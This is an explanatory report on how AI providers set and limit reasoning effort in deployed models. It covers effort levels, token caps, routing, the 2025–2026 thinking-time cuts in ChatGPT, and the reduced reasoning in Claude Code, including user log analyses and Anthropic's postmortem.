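# Whether AI Providers Limit the Reasoning of Deployed Models, and How to Tell

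## What is test-time compute, and where can it be limited?

Test-time compute is the computation an AI model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token requires a pass through the model's network, so a model uses more test-time compute when it writes more before answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models, which write out their working in what are called reasoning tokens before they reply. The companies that serve these models pay for the hardware that generates reasoning tokens, and they can change how many a model generates without retraining it.

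In *What Is Reasoning* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher describes a model's working as ordinary text that the model has learned to write in a scratchpad before its final answer. Special markers around the scratchpad let software keep it off the user's screen. Sebastian Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that models learn to produce this text when developers give them mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check, and reward them for correct final answers. In the training of DeepSeek-R1, an early and well-documented case, the reward did not depend on the content of the working, yet the model learned to backtrack and correct its mistakes.

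Models differ greatly in how much they write to solve the same problem. On one competition problem about apple trees, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* counted an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 268 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Both models answered 220 apples in the sample traces. Token counts are a fair measure of one model's effort but a poor way to compare effort between models.

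### Why more reasoning helps, and where it stops helping

Without a scratchpad, a model's first attempt is also its answer, as Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use Claude, points out. Working on the page gives the model room to try an approach, check an intermediate result and drop a path that fails. That room is worth more on some questions than on others, as the scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) show. Users can set these models to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger one got the following percentages right:

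| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, no tools) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |

Raising test-time compute from low to high adds 42 points in competition mathematics but 4 in general knowledge, where answers depend mostly on what the model learned in training.

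OpenAI describes the returns to test-time compute as roughly log-linear on most tasks. This means accuracy is about *a* + *b* log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens, so each doubling of *n* adds about the same number of points. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 improves accuracy about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, which takes ten times as many additional tokens. A provider might therefore want to limit reasoning, because halving it saves about half the cost of generating it and loses only the accuracy gained from one doubling.

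The pattern also holds within a single test. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested the smaller gpt-oss model on 160 items sorted by how hard people found them. Compared with low effort, high effort raised the model's score from 53.8% to 69.2% on the hardest third but gave no advantage on the easiest third. The hardest third had only 52 items, so the gap is eight questions, though the statistical trend across all items is in the same direction.

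Accuracy eventually stops improving as test-time compute increases. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy levelled off at moderate amounts of compute on easier mathematics sets, and much later on AIME and GPQA. Extra compute did not help with problems that were entirely beyond a model's ability. More compute can also lower accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports lower accuracy at maximum effort for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on a coding test. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of AI agents in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

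Some of the evidence for such "overthinking" is weaker than it looks. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, found that the gpt-oss models use more tokens on questions they get wrong. We would expect this even without overthinking, since models take longer on hard questions and get them wrong more often. The study also found that high reasoning effort gave better results overall than medium.

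### What an effort level is

In the gpt-oss models, the effort level is a line of text in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's message. When the software inserts "Reasoning: low", the model tends to write a shorter scratchpad, because that line appeared many times in its training. DeepSeek V4's top setting works similarly, with an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Raschka notes that pasting that sentence into another model's prompt would not have the same effect, because the sentence only selects a behaviour learned in training.

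Developers create the behaviour mostly by penalizing long outputs during training. For Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, the requested effort *e* is a number between 0 and 1, and training subtracts a penalty λ(*e*) from the reward for each token generated. The penalty is high when *e* is low, so the model learns to be brief when the prompt asks for low effort. Kimi K3's developers used a harsher penalty. On simple checkable tasks, a correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer that exceeded its token budget earned −1.

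The effort setting influences how much a model reasons, but the amount still varies widely. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of social bias in model answers, found that gpt-oss-120b used an average of 86 reasoning tokens on its questions at medium effort and 24 at low effort. The median at low effort was zero, so the model wrote no reasoning at least half the time.

OpenAI has not published how effort works in its closed models, but Raschka presumes that the menu in ChatGPT likewise maps to a line in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* confirms that the effort value becomes part of the prompt. If effort is set by a line in the prompt, a provider can make a model reason less by editing that line, which users never see, without changing the model's name or weights.

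### One request, followed through

When someone asks an AI app why a program keeps crashing, the reasoning can be reduced at no fewer than six points between the question and the answer.

The app first attaches an effort level, using the default unless the user has chosen one. The default can change between models. Anthropic's *Effort*, written for programmers, lists high as the default for Claude Opus 5 and earlier Opus models, and medium for Opus 5.5. Google also lowered its default from high in Gemini 3 Flash to medium in Gemini 3.5 Flash. However, an effort label does not correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5, and *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, found that similar labels often stood for very different token budgets in different model families. A lower default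 is therefore a reason to suspect less reasoning, but only a token count can confirm it.

Default settings can also make everyday performance lower than advertised, even if the provider never reduces reasoning after release. OpenAI's main charts for gpt-oss show results at high effort, but the default is medium. On AIME 2025, the model scores 92.5% at high effort and 80.0% at medium.

If an app buys access through a relay, a company that passes requests on to a developer's programming interface, the effort label may change meaning. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, documents how the relay OpenRouter converts labels for models that need a token budget. OpenRouter multiplies the request's limit on total output by 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high, and keeps the result between 1,024 and 128,000 tokens. "High" therefore sets a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens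 when the output limit is 20,000, and 4,000 when it is 5,000. Vercel, which runs another relay, states that "max" can become the next level down on some routes.

Next, a router may choose which model or mode handles the question. Routing to a smaller model saves compute on every token, even if the number of tokens doesn't fall. It need not reduce accuracy much. For example, the smaller gpt-oss model at high effort scores 91.7% on AIME 2025, ahead of the larger one at medium effort. GPT-5's Auto mode in ChatGPT selected the effort automatically. Raschka judges it "probably more miss than hit" and could no longer find it in the interface in 2026.

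The server then assembles the conversation so far, and may leave out the reasoning from earlier turns. Without it, the model has its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, and must redo the work or continue without it. This is often deliberate and harmless. OpenAI tells anyone running gpt-oss to remove old reasoning because the model is designed to work that way. For its closed models, OpenAI removes earlier reasoning by default in those released before GPT-5.6 and keeps it in the GPT-5.6 family. Anthropic keeps it in recent Claude models and removes it in older ones. Removal counts as a limit when the model is supposed to have its earlier reasoning.

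The model now decides how long to reason. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking, and Google's "dynamic thinking" is similar. At high effort, Claude almost always thinks before it answers. At medium effort it may skip thinking on simple queries, and at low effort it usually skips it on simple tasks. A model can therefore reason too little if it mistakes a hard question for an easy one. Developers can also reduce reasoning through the system prompt, without changing the effort level. Anthropic gives them a sentence that tells Claude to respond directly when in doubt, but warns that such steering can lower quality.

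A token cap can end a model's work early. Anthropic describes effort as soft guidance and the cap as a strict limit. Programmers usually set the cap, and when a request to OpenAI's interface reaches it, the response is marked incomplete and sometimes contains no visible answer. Providers can also set a default cap. Google Cloud lets models older than Gemini 3 think for up to 8,192 tokens unless the programmer sets a budget. That is a quarter of the maximum that Google's own interface allows for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With open-weight models, a cap can stop the thinking but still allow an answer. When Qwen3 reaches its thinking budget, the software closes the scratchpad, inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and lets the model answer from the reasoning it has done so far.

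Finally, some products run several attempts in parallel and combine them, for instance by majority vote. A provider that went from eight attempts to four would halve the compute without shortening any attempt, and users might not notice. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, combined three runs of one system, using three times as many tokens as a single run. This changed the average score by −0.2 or +0.5 points, depending on the method. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points, so the runs contained better answers that the combining methods missed.

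### Worse or slower answers with the reasoning intact

A served model can get worse even when its reasoning is not shortened. For example, a provider can store the model's parameters at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and may reduce accuracy. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, keeping more than 90% of the parameters at 4.25 bits each so that the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. It also ran the later stages of training in that format, so the published scores already include any loss. If a provider instead compressed a model after release, users could get worse answers with just as many reasoning tokens.

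When a server processes requests in larger batches, it produces more tokens in total, but each user's tokens arrive more slowly. The answer takes longer, although the model does the same amount of reasoning, which is one reason the link between latency and reasoning needs its own formula. Software bugs can garble output or pick the wrong tokens however long the model reasons. A bug that deletes reasoning from the conversation, however, counts as a limit in effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

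### What outsiders get to see

All of this is hard to check with the large closed models because users cannot read their reasoning. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its newer models return an empty field by default. OpenAI and Google provide summaries to programmers who request them through the API. The motive is largely commercial, since rivals could train their own models on the raw text, as Nous Research explains. Anthropic's stated reason is to prevent misuse.

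Users can still see token counts, because all three developers charge for the full hidden reasoning, and OpenAI and Google also report the number of reasoning tokens with each response. In 2025 Nous Research compared the text that models returned with the tokens their developers billed. Open-weight models returned about three characters per billed token, the normal ratio for unaltered text. Gemini returned about one, which suggests a condensed version. OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's returned about 0.3. The separate counts of reasoning tokens were often unreliable. Some covered only the rewritten text, and others exceeded the length of the whole response.

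The effort level reported in a response may not be the level that was used. OpenAI lets programmers change the effort in the middle of a conversation, but the response still reports the level from the original request. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* cites earlier work that calls hidden but billed tokens a moral hazard, since only the seller knows how many it produced. App users usually have even less information, often just a label and the time they waited.

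### Announced, admitted later, or never disclosed

People who complain about "nerfed" models tend to confuse three situations, which can be distinguished by comparing the date a limit took effect with the date the developer told users about it.

In the first case, the provider discloses the change before making it or at the same time. The lower default in Claude Opus 5.5 is of this kind, and is hardly secret, at least for programmers who read the documentation. In the second case, the provider explains the change days or weeks after making it, perhaps after complaints. The limit is hidden until then, but the later admission is useful evidence because it gives dates and causes against which outsiders can check their own measurements. The changes to thinking time in ChatGPT and Gemini, and the decline in Claude Code's reasoning in early 2026, also need to be sorted by when the change happened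 and when the provider disclosed it.

Some cases are borderline because the provider has published the rule but doesn't notify the programmer when it applies. For example, if a programmer switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, Anthropic's API returns no error and "silently disables thinking for that request". A careful programmer can still spot this from the missing thinking block.

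The third situation is a limit that the developer never discloses, so nobody can list the cases. An outsider can only infer such a limit from token counts, speed or scores, after ruling out compression, batching and bugs as causes. Failing to find a limit is also weak evidence that none exists if the test questions were easy, because a model can lose much of its reasoning and still get the same score on such questions.

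## How has thinking time been changed in ChatGPT and Gemini?

OpenAI has lowered the default thinking time in ChatGPT at least three times. It announced the first cut, in September 2025, and gave users a menu to undo it. It made the second on 10 January 2026 and the third on 3 February, and disclosed both on 4 February. There is only a weak allegation that Google made a similar change in its Gemini app.

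### The menu of September 2025

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, paying ChatGPT users could select GPT-5 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. Some found it slow. In September, OpenAI added a menu for thinking time. Plus subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan could also choose Light or Heavy. TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5's thinking time for faster or smarter answers* reported that Standard was the new default and that Extended was the level Plus users had before.

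A Plus subscriber who never opened the menu therefore got less reasoning than before from the same model. OpenAI explained the menu on its website and anyone could switch back to Extended, so the limit was not hidden. However, the menu was available only on the web at first, and OpenAI promised it for the phone apps "in the coming weeks".

A less noticed change on 3 October affected conversations that showed acute distress. ChatGPT's router had been sending these to reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model, so that people would get help sooner. OpenAI wrote that Instant now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, but gave no figures.

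### The cuts of January and February 2026

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking-time levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking, then the current model. The same update also lowered Extended, which OpenAI describes as unintentional. On 3 February the company made "another small reduction" to Standard, and on 4 February it restored Extended to its earlier setting. It did not publish the size of any of these changes. Its release notes through May 2026 record no reversal of the cuts to Standard and Light.

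All of these dates come from one entry in the release notes, dated 4 February. OpenAI posted two entries in January after the first cut, one about the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant and one about retiring older models, but neither mentions thinking time. An OpenAI employee wrote on 5 February that the faster defaults were "now documented in the release notes", which suggests that they had not been before. Unless OpenAI announced the January cut somewhere other than the release notes, it was a hidden limit for 25 days. The accidental part of the cut counts too, because people who had chosen Extended were getting less thinking time than they had asked for.

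The employee credited outsiders with finding the mistake, writing on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that OpenAI had restored Extended after "Tibor and others pointed it out". The employee is almost certainly Ted Sanders, whose account was used to answer questions on OpenAI's behalf in that discussion the same day. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) identifies Sanders as a research manager at OpenAI. Tibor is presumably Tibor Blaho, who posts on X as btibor91.

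Blaho's post had come up in an earlier Hacker News discussion, davidbarker's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, about a speed-up in OpenAI's programming interface (API). One commenter suspected that OpenAI had achieved the speed-up by lowering the reasoning effort. Sanders denied this, writing that the time per token had fallen and that the model's weights and quality were the same. A user called deaux objected that the original complaint had also been about ChatGPT, and linked to Blaho's post. The post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 18:32 UTC on 3 February, the day before OpenAI's entry.

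Sanders and deaux could both be right, because OpenAI makes different promises about its API than about ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In the later discussion, Sanders wrote that OpenAI does not change the weights or behaviour of API models after release, except for models whose names indicate that they update. Sanders had said much the same in June 2025, when OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model and customers wondered whether it had also changed the model. But in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may adjust the default thinking time, edit the system prompt or test different versions on different users. Sanders wrote that the company tries to log such changes, but "not every small change gets logged".

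Someone monitoring GPT-5.2 through the API in January would probably have found no change in thinking time, and might have concluded that ChatGPT subscribers were imagining one.

### Was it about cost?

OpenAI says it made the January cut because users prefer faster responses, and it attributes the February cut to testing. Sanders wrote that the aim was purely to improve the product after common complaints about waiting, and that "Cost was not a goal here."

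Some evidence supports this account. OpenAI had also cited complaints about waiting as the reason for the September menu, months earlier. Extended remained available to anyone who wanted longer reasoning, and OpenAI restored it soon after outsiders reported the mistake. But less reasoning saves money whether or not that is the goal, and only OpenAI can see the experiments it cites. The opposite case is no better documented. In *Smart Only at Launch?*, Editor J repeats an allegation that OpenAI halved reasoning effort for all subscribers when a free launch of Codex brought in 200,000 users. That would point to a shortage of capacity, but Editor J offers no measurements to support the allegation.

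Even if OpenAI's motive was as stated, user preference is a poor guide to how much reasoning a model needs. Users notice a long wait, but they may not notice a subtle error in a tax calculation for months, if ever, so when asked which version they prefer, they will tend to choose the faster one. OpenAI says its experiments look for the best balance between answer quality and speed, but it doesn't say how it measures quality.

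Some complaints from the GPT-5.2 period do not match the official record. In a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a user reported that Heavy thinking time on similar tasks had dropped from 30 minutes to 10–15, but OpenAI lists no change to Heavy. The user could not tell whether the model was running faster or reasoning less. The same post mentions generation speeds of 4 and 14 tokens per second at different times, which could explain the whole drop without any cut in reasoning.

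### What juice values are

Users who wanted a better measure than response time turned to a number called "juice", reportedly OpenAI's internal measure of reasoning effort. TechBriefly reported the values for GPT-5 Thinking when the menu appeared. They are shown here with OpenAI's later changes to the same levels in GPT-5.2 and the levels' names in GPT-6, which ChatGPT began offering in autumn 2026.

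| Level | Plans, September 2025 | Reported juice, GPT-5 | Changes in early 2026, GPT-5.2 | Name under GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Pro | 5 | Lowered 10 January | No stated equivalent |
| Standard | Plus and Pro | 18 | Lowered 10 January and 3 February | Medium |
| Extended | Plus and Pro | 64 | Lowered 10 January, restored 4 February | High |
| Heavy | Pro | 200 | None recorded | No stated equivalent |

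If these values are right, the September menu lowered the default juice for Plus users from 64 to 18, a 72% cut. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether juice is proportional to the number of reasoning tokens. If it is, reasoning also fell by 72%, a little under two halvings, which would matter far more in competition mathematics than in general knowledge.

### Can a model report its own setting?

Users obtain juice values by asking the model for them. If ChatGPT's effort level is a line in the system prompt, as it is in gpt-oss, the model can copy the number from there, even though it cannot measure the computation it is using or know in advance how many tokens it will write.

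The events of early 2026 are the best test of the method so far. The reply from deaux accuses OpenAI of blocking "the prompt used to figure this out", and another commenter in davidbarker's discussion asked Sanders whether the company alters juice levels. The evidence against ChatGPT therefore probably included juice readings. If so, those readings revealed a reduction in Extended that OpenAI had not announced and says it had not intended. The model could not have learned of the reduction from its training data or the news. OpenAI then confirmed it and gave its date.

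That is a real success, but it is only one case. Nobody seems to have counted how often such readings raised false alarms, and people remember correct alarms better than false ones. The claim that OpenAI blocked the prompt comes from one user. Even if true, it shows little about OpenAI's motive, since companies often try to keep their system prompts private for ordinary commercial reasons.

A reading can mislead in several ways. If the prompt contains no such number, the model may make one up, particularly if the question implies that one exists. A newer model may also repeat a value from 2025, since newspapers and forums have printed those and the model could get them from its training data or a web search. An unfamiliar number is therefore better evidence than a familiar one. Even a genuine number may be incomplete, because a token cap or a switch to a smaller model can reduce reasoning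 without changing the effort line. And if OpenAI is trying different settings on different users, one person's reading may not hold for anyone else. During the launch of GPT-5.2, some participants in the forum discussion *GPT 5.2 is rolling out right now!* saw two thinking levels in the menu, while others saw four.

The published values also differ. A participant in that discussion listed the internal values for GPT-5.2 Pro in the API as 64 for medium effort, 256 for high and 768 for xhigh, without giving a source. The same person saw little point in asking which of these ChatGPT used, because OpenAI could vary the amount of reasoning to suit its computing needs. In March 2026 Editor J, relying on the X user chetaslua, gave 200 for the API, 128 for Pro subscribers and 64 for Plus subscribers.

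Some of this disagreement may be harmless. OpenAI says that it tunes thinking time separately for each model, so 64 could be Extended on GPT-5 and medium on GPT-5.2. But a single value for each subscription makes little sense when subscribers can choose between several levels, unless it is the default or the maximum, and the article does not specify which. Editor J is also too quick to see decline elsewhere, treating a drop in GPT-5.4's pass rate on a coding tracker from 58% to 50% in four days as a cause for concern. The 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 71% and 37% to 63%, which implies about 50 tasks a day, so the drop amounts to about four tasks.

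Juice readings can be tested fairly easily in the API, where the programmer sets the effort level and OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens. A tester could ask the same model for its juice value many times at each level, in fresh conversations with web search switched off. If the answers were consistent, rose with the effort level and tracked the token counts on a fixed set of problems, the readings would deserve some trust, at least for that model. ChatGPT doesn't show users token counts, so a tester there could instead ask the same question every day from several accounts. If the number stayed the same for weeks and then changed for every account on the same day, the model would be unlikely to have made it up.

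### The claim about Gemini

Google introduced the lower default with a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and did not reduce the reasoning of an existing one. In March 2026, chetaslua also claimed that a hidden system prompt held Gemini 3.1 in Google's app to an effort of 0.5. Editor J writes that other users saw similar patterns, but many people first took the number for a hallucination, and Google had not replied. No token count or dated series of readings supports the claim.

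### ChatGPT's settings since then

OpenAI has disclosed most of its later changes to thinking in ChatGPT, and many of them concern which model is used. From 18 March 2026, ChatGPT switched Plus and Pro subscribers who used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that users could not select from the menu. OpenAI described this as a way to keep reasoning available during heavy use.

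GPT-5.6 followed in July, with six effort levels in the API: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Willison (2026) had each of its three versions draw a pelican at every level. The cheapest drawing, by the small Luna model with no reasoning, cost 0.71 cents, and the most expensive, by the large Sol model at max, cost 48.55 cents. This 68-fold difference reflects both the models' different prices and the effort settings.

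In August, ChatGPT's thinking menu became a slider, available on phones as well as on the web. Free users got a Think button that gives Luna more time on hard questions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that Plus and Pro subscribers now get both instant and longer-reasoned answers from the same model, a new version of Sol. OpenAI tuned this version for everyday conversation and offers it only in ChatGPT's Chat mode, while Codex and the agent product Work kept the existing version. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex therefore shows little about the version in Chat.

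The GPT-6 slider has five levels: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes Medium as standard thinking and High as extended thinking, so the two levels from September 2025 remain under new names. Plus subscribers can go up to High, and the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans include the two levels above it. OpenAI was still adding levels in Codex in November, when Willison ran GPT-6.2 at an effort level called Ultra.

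When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" in the model menu to the new model "at the same effort", but the amount of reasoning at that effort level may have changed. Subscribers can also drop to a lower level without touching the slider. According to OpenAI's help pages, when a user on the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, an older model at a level three steps lower. For users who reach their limit on the ordinary thinking levels, OpenAI says on the same page only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model".

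## Why did Claude Code think less in early 2026?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a user's files and runs tests with little supervision. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that it had become careless. Anthropic has confirmed that it lowered the default effort in March and that a bug then deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. But the largest fall in reasoning that outsiders measured came before both, in February, around the time adaptive thinking became the default with a new model.

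### What the logs showed

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on the GitHub page where Claude Code users report bugs. It drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted the complaint's conclusion that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Press reports credited the analysis to Laurenzo, but the logs came from the programmer Ben Vanik, whose full report is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

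Claude Code keeps a log of each session on the user's computer. Vanik had 6,852 of these logs, from 30 January to 1 April, covering four programming projects. They contained 17,871 thinking blocks (continuous stretches of reasoning) and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command). The clearest change was in how much code the model read before changing any.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
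|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Self-corrections such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily damage the surrounding code. In Vanik's logs, for example, the model inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it.

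Reasoning became shorter too. Vanik estimates that the median thinking block had about 2,200 characters from 30 January to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first five days of March, and 600 from 12 March on.

### Estimating hidden reasoning from its signature

By 12 March, Anthropic had hidden all the thinking text in Vanik's logs, so the last of those estimates had to be indirect. Each thinking block comes with a signature, a long string of characters that Claude Code stores and sends back on later turns. *Thinking encryption*, a guide from AWS, which also sells access to Claude, explains that the signature contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Encrypted text usually gets longer as the original text does, so more reasoning produces a longer signature.

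Vanik had both a signature and readable thinking text for 7,146 blocks. The correlation between their lengths was 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so Vanik could estimate the length of the thinking in the other 10,725 blocks from their signatures alone. The report's figures imply that the length of the thinking is roughly the signature's length divided by 2.65.

However, the readable text was only a summary of the reasoning, as AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) confirms for Claude 4 models. The full reasoning behind a typical 2,200-character summary was therefore probably longer. This has little effect on the percentage changes. If anything, the signature is a better guide to the amount of reasoning than the summary, because the signature contains the full reasoning.

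The typical block of reasoning very likely did get shorter in February. Every thinking block in the logs had readable text until 4 March, so Vanik could have measured the drop from 2,200 to 720 characters directly, without relying on signatures. Anthropic might have begun writing shorter summaries at the same time, but then summaries and signatures would probably not have matched so closely across the whole set.

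### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied within days. He disputed one part of the analysis and offered explanations for another.

The disputed part was the hiding of the thinking text. In Vanik's logs, the share of hidden blocks rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% on 12 March. It passed half on 8 March, the day a user separately reported a drop in quality, and Vanik treats the match in dates as evidence. Cherny answered that hiding the text was "a UI-only change" that saved time, because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries, and did not affect the reasoning itself.

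Vanik's own numbers support Cherny here, since the estimated median was 560 characters just before the text disappeared and 600 afterwards. Cherny's other objection, that Claude might have mistaken missing text for missing thinking when it analysed the logs for Vanik, is weaker. The analysis counted the hidden blocks and estimated their length from the signatures, which Cherny did not mention in the reply.

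Hiding the text could still have made the product worse to use. One commenter wrote that they read the thinking to stop Claude when it was heading in the wrong direction. Without that text, a user finds out about a mistake only when the edit appears.

Cherny did not dispute that reasoning had fallen 67% by late February, and named two changes that "would have impacted this". Adaptive thinking became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium on 3 March. The March change can't explain a fall in February, so the remaining possible causes are adaptive thinking and the new model. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking tends to work better than a fixed budget and that Anthropic had evaluated both changes carefully, but gave no figures.

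### Was the lower effort hidden?

Anthropic disclosed the cut in default effort, so it was not a hidden limit as this report uses the term. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists the cut under 4 March, a day later than Cherny's date, and calls medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" for Opus 4.6. Users also saw a dialog explaining the change, and the next day's version began showing the effort level on screen while Claude worked. The Fortune article *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the changes as quietly made, which is hard to reconcile with the dialog.

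Many people still missed it. One programmer on Hacker News learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and lost about a day's work. Anthropic later added more notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. They may have preferred that setting, or closed the dialog without reading it. Nolan reports that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could not change the default.

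Anthropic reduced Claude Code's thinking partly to shorten waits, because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Cherny also openly described medium effort as a good tradeoff among factors that included cost, whereas OpenAI denied that cost was a goal when it cut thinking time in ChatGPT. Less thinking also made subscribers' usage allowances last longer.

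It is less clear when everyone got high effort back. Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April. The changelog entry for that day restores high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude Code with an API key or through a cloud provider. It does not mention individual Pro and Max subscribers, although Anthropic had lowered the default for Max subscribers, among others, in March. No entry from 7 April until 18 April mentions a change for them. By 23 April, Anthropic said that all users defaulted to high or above.

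### Turns with no reasoning at all

Some people had trouble even at high effort. Cherny asked them to submit examples, and a user called JamesSwift sent five conversations. Cherny read them and confirmed from Anthropic's records that every request was sent at high effort. The turns with deep reasoning were correct, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number for Stripe's payment software and a list of packages to install.

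Cherny attributed the problem to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns", although Claude is supposed to think almost always at high effort. If he is right, an effort label can be accurate even when the model does no thinking on the question that needs it.

Five conversations are a small sample, and JamesSwift chose them because they had gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often Claude skips thinking, or how often it does so and still answers correctly. Comparing turns within each conversation is more useful because the model and setting were the same. Claude did better on the turns where it reasoned, although the requests also differed from turn to turn.

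As a temporary fix, Cherny suggested a setting that turns off adaptive thinking and gives the model a fixed thinking budget. One user reported a huge improvement. JamesSwift reported similarly poor results and sent three more conversations, which suggests that skipped reasoning was not the only problem. The fix does not work on Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, or on later models, because they no longer support fixed budgets, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

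### The postmortem of 23 April

On 23 April, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the problems to three changes to the harness and none to the models.

| Change | In force | Models affected | When Anthropic explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March |
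| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 23 April |
| System prompt limiting text to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in final answers | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 23 April |

The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the server with every request. To avoid processing it all each time, the server keeps a temporary copy in a cache, which it discards after a period of inactivity. When someone returns to an old session, the server has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten that first request by removing old reasoning if the session had been idle for more than an hour. The program should have done this once, but it repeated the instruction on every turn for the rest of the session, so only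 the latest block of reasoning survived.

Claude could still see its earlier edits but not why it had made them. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, the bug removed even the reasoning from the current turn. Because of the constant deletions, the conversation no longer matched the cached copy, so the server had to process more text each time, which took more computation. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

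The bug was in effect a hidden limit, though Anthropic did not intend it. Users went four weeks without an explanation, and the changelog for the version that fixed the bug lists dozens of other repairs but not this one. Some programmers routinely work in stale sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he sent more prompts to stale sessions than to fresh ones.

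The word limits applied to what Claude wrote for the user, not to its hidden reasoning, but notes between tool calls can help a model keep track of a task. Anthropic had tested the new instructions for weeks without finding a problem. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the word limits in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The postmortem does not name that evaluation or give a margin of error, so the size of the effect is uncertain. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who found the instructions still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them.

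Anthropic says that none of the three changes affected its API, so an outsider who tested Claude directly through the API would have missed them, just as API tests of GPT-5.2 would have missed the cuts in ChatGPT. But people who pay for Claude Code by the token, through an API key, also had the lower default. The changelog entry of 7 April shows that their default was raised from medium too.

Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Many employees were using versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed thinking hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic says that users made the fixes possible by sending specific, reproducible examples.

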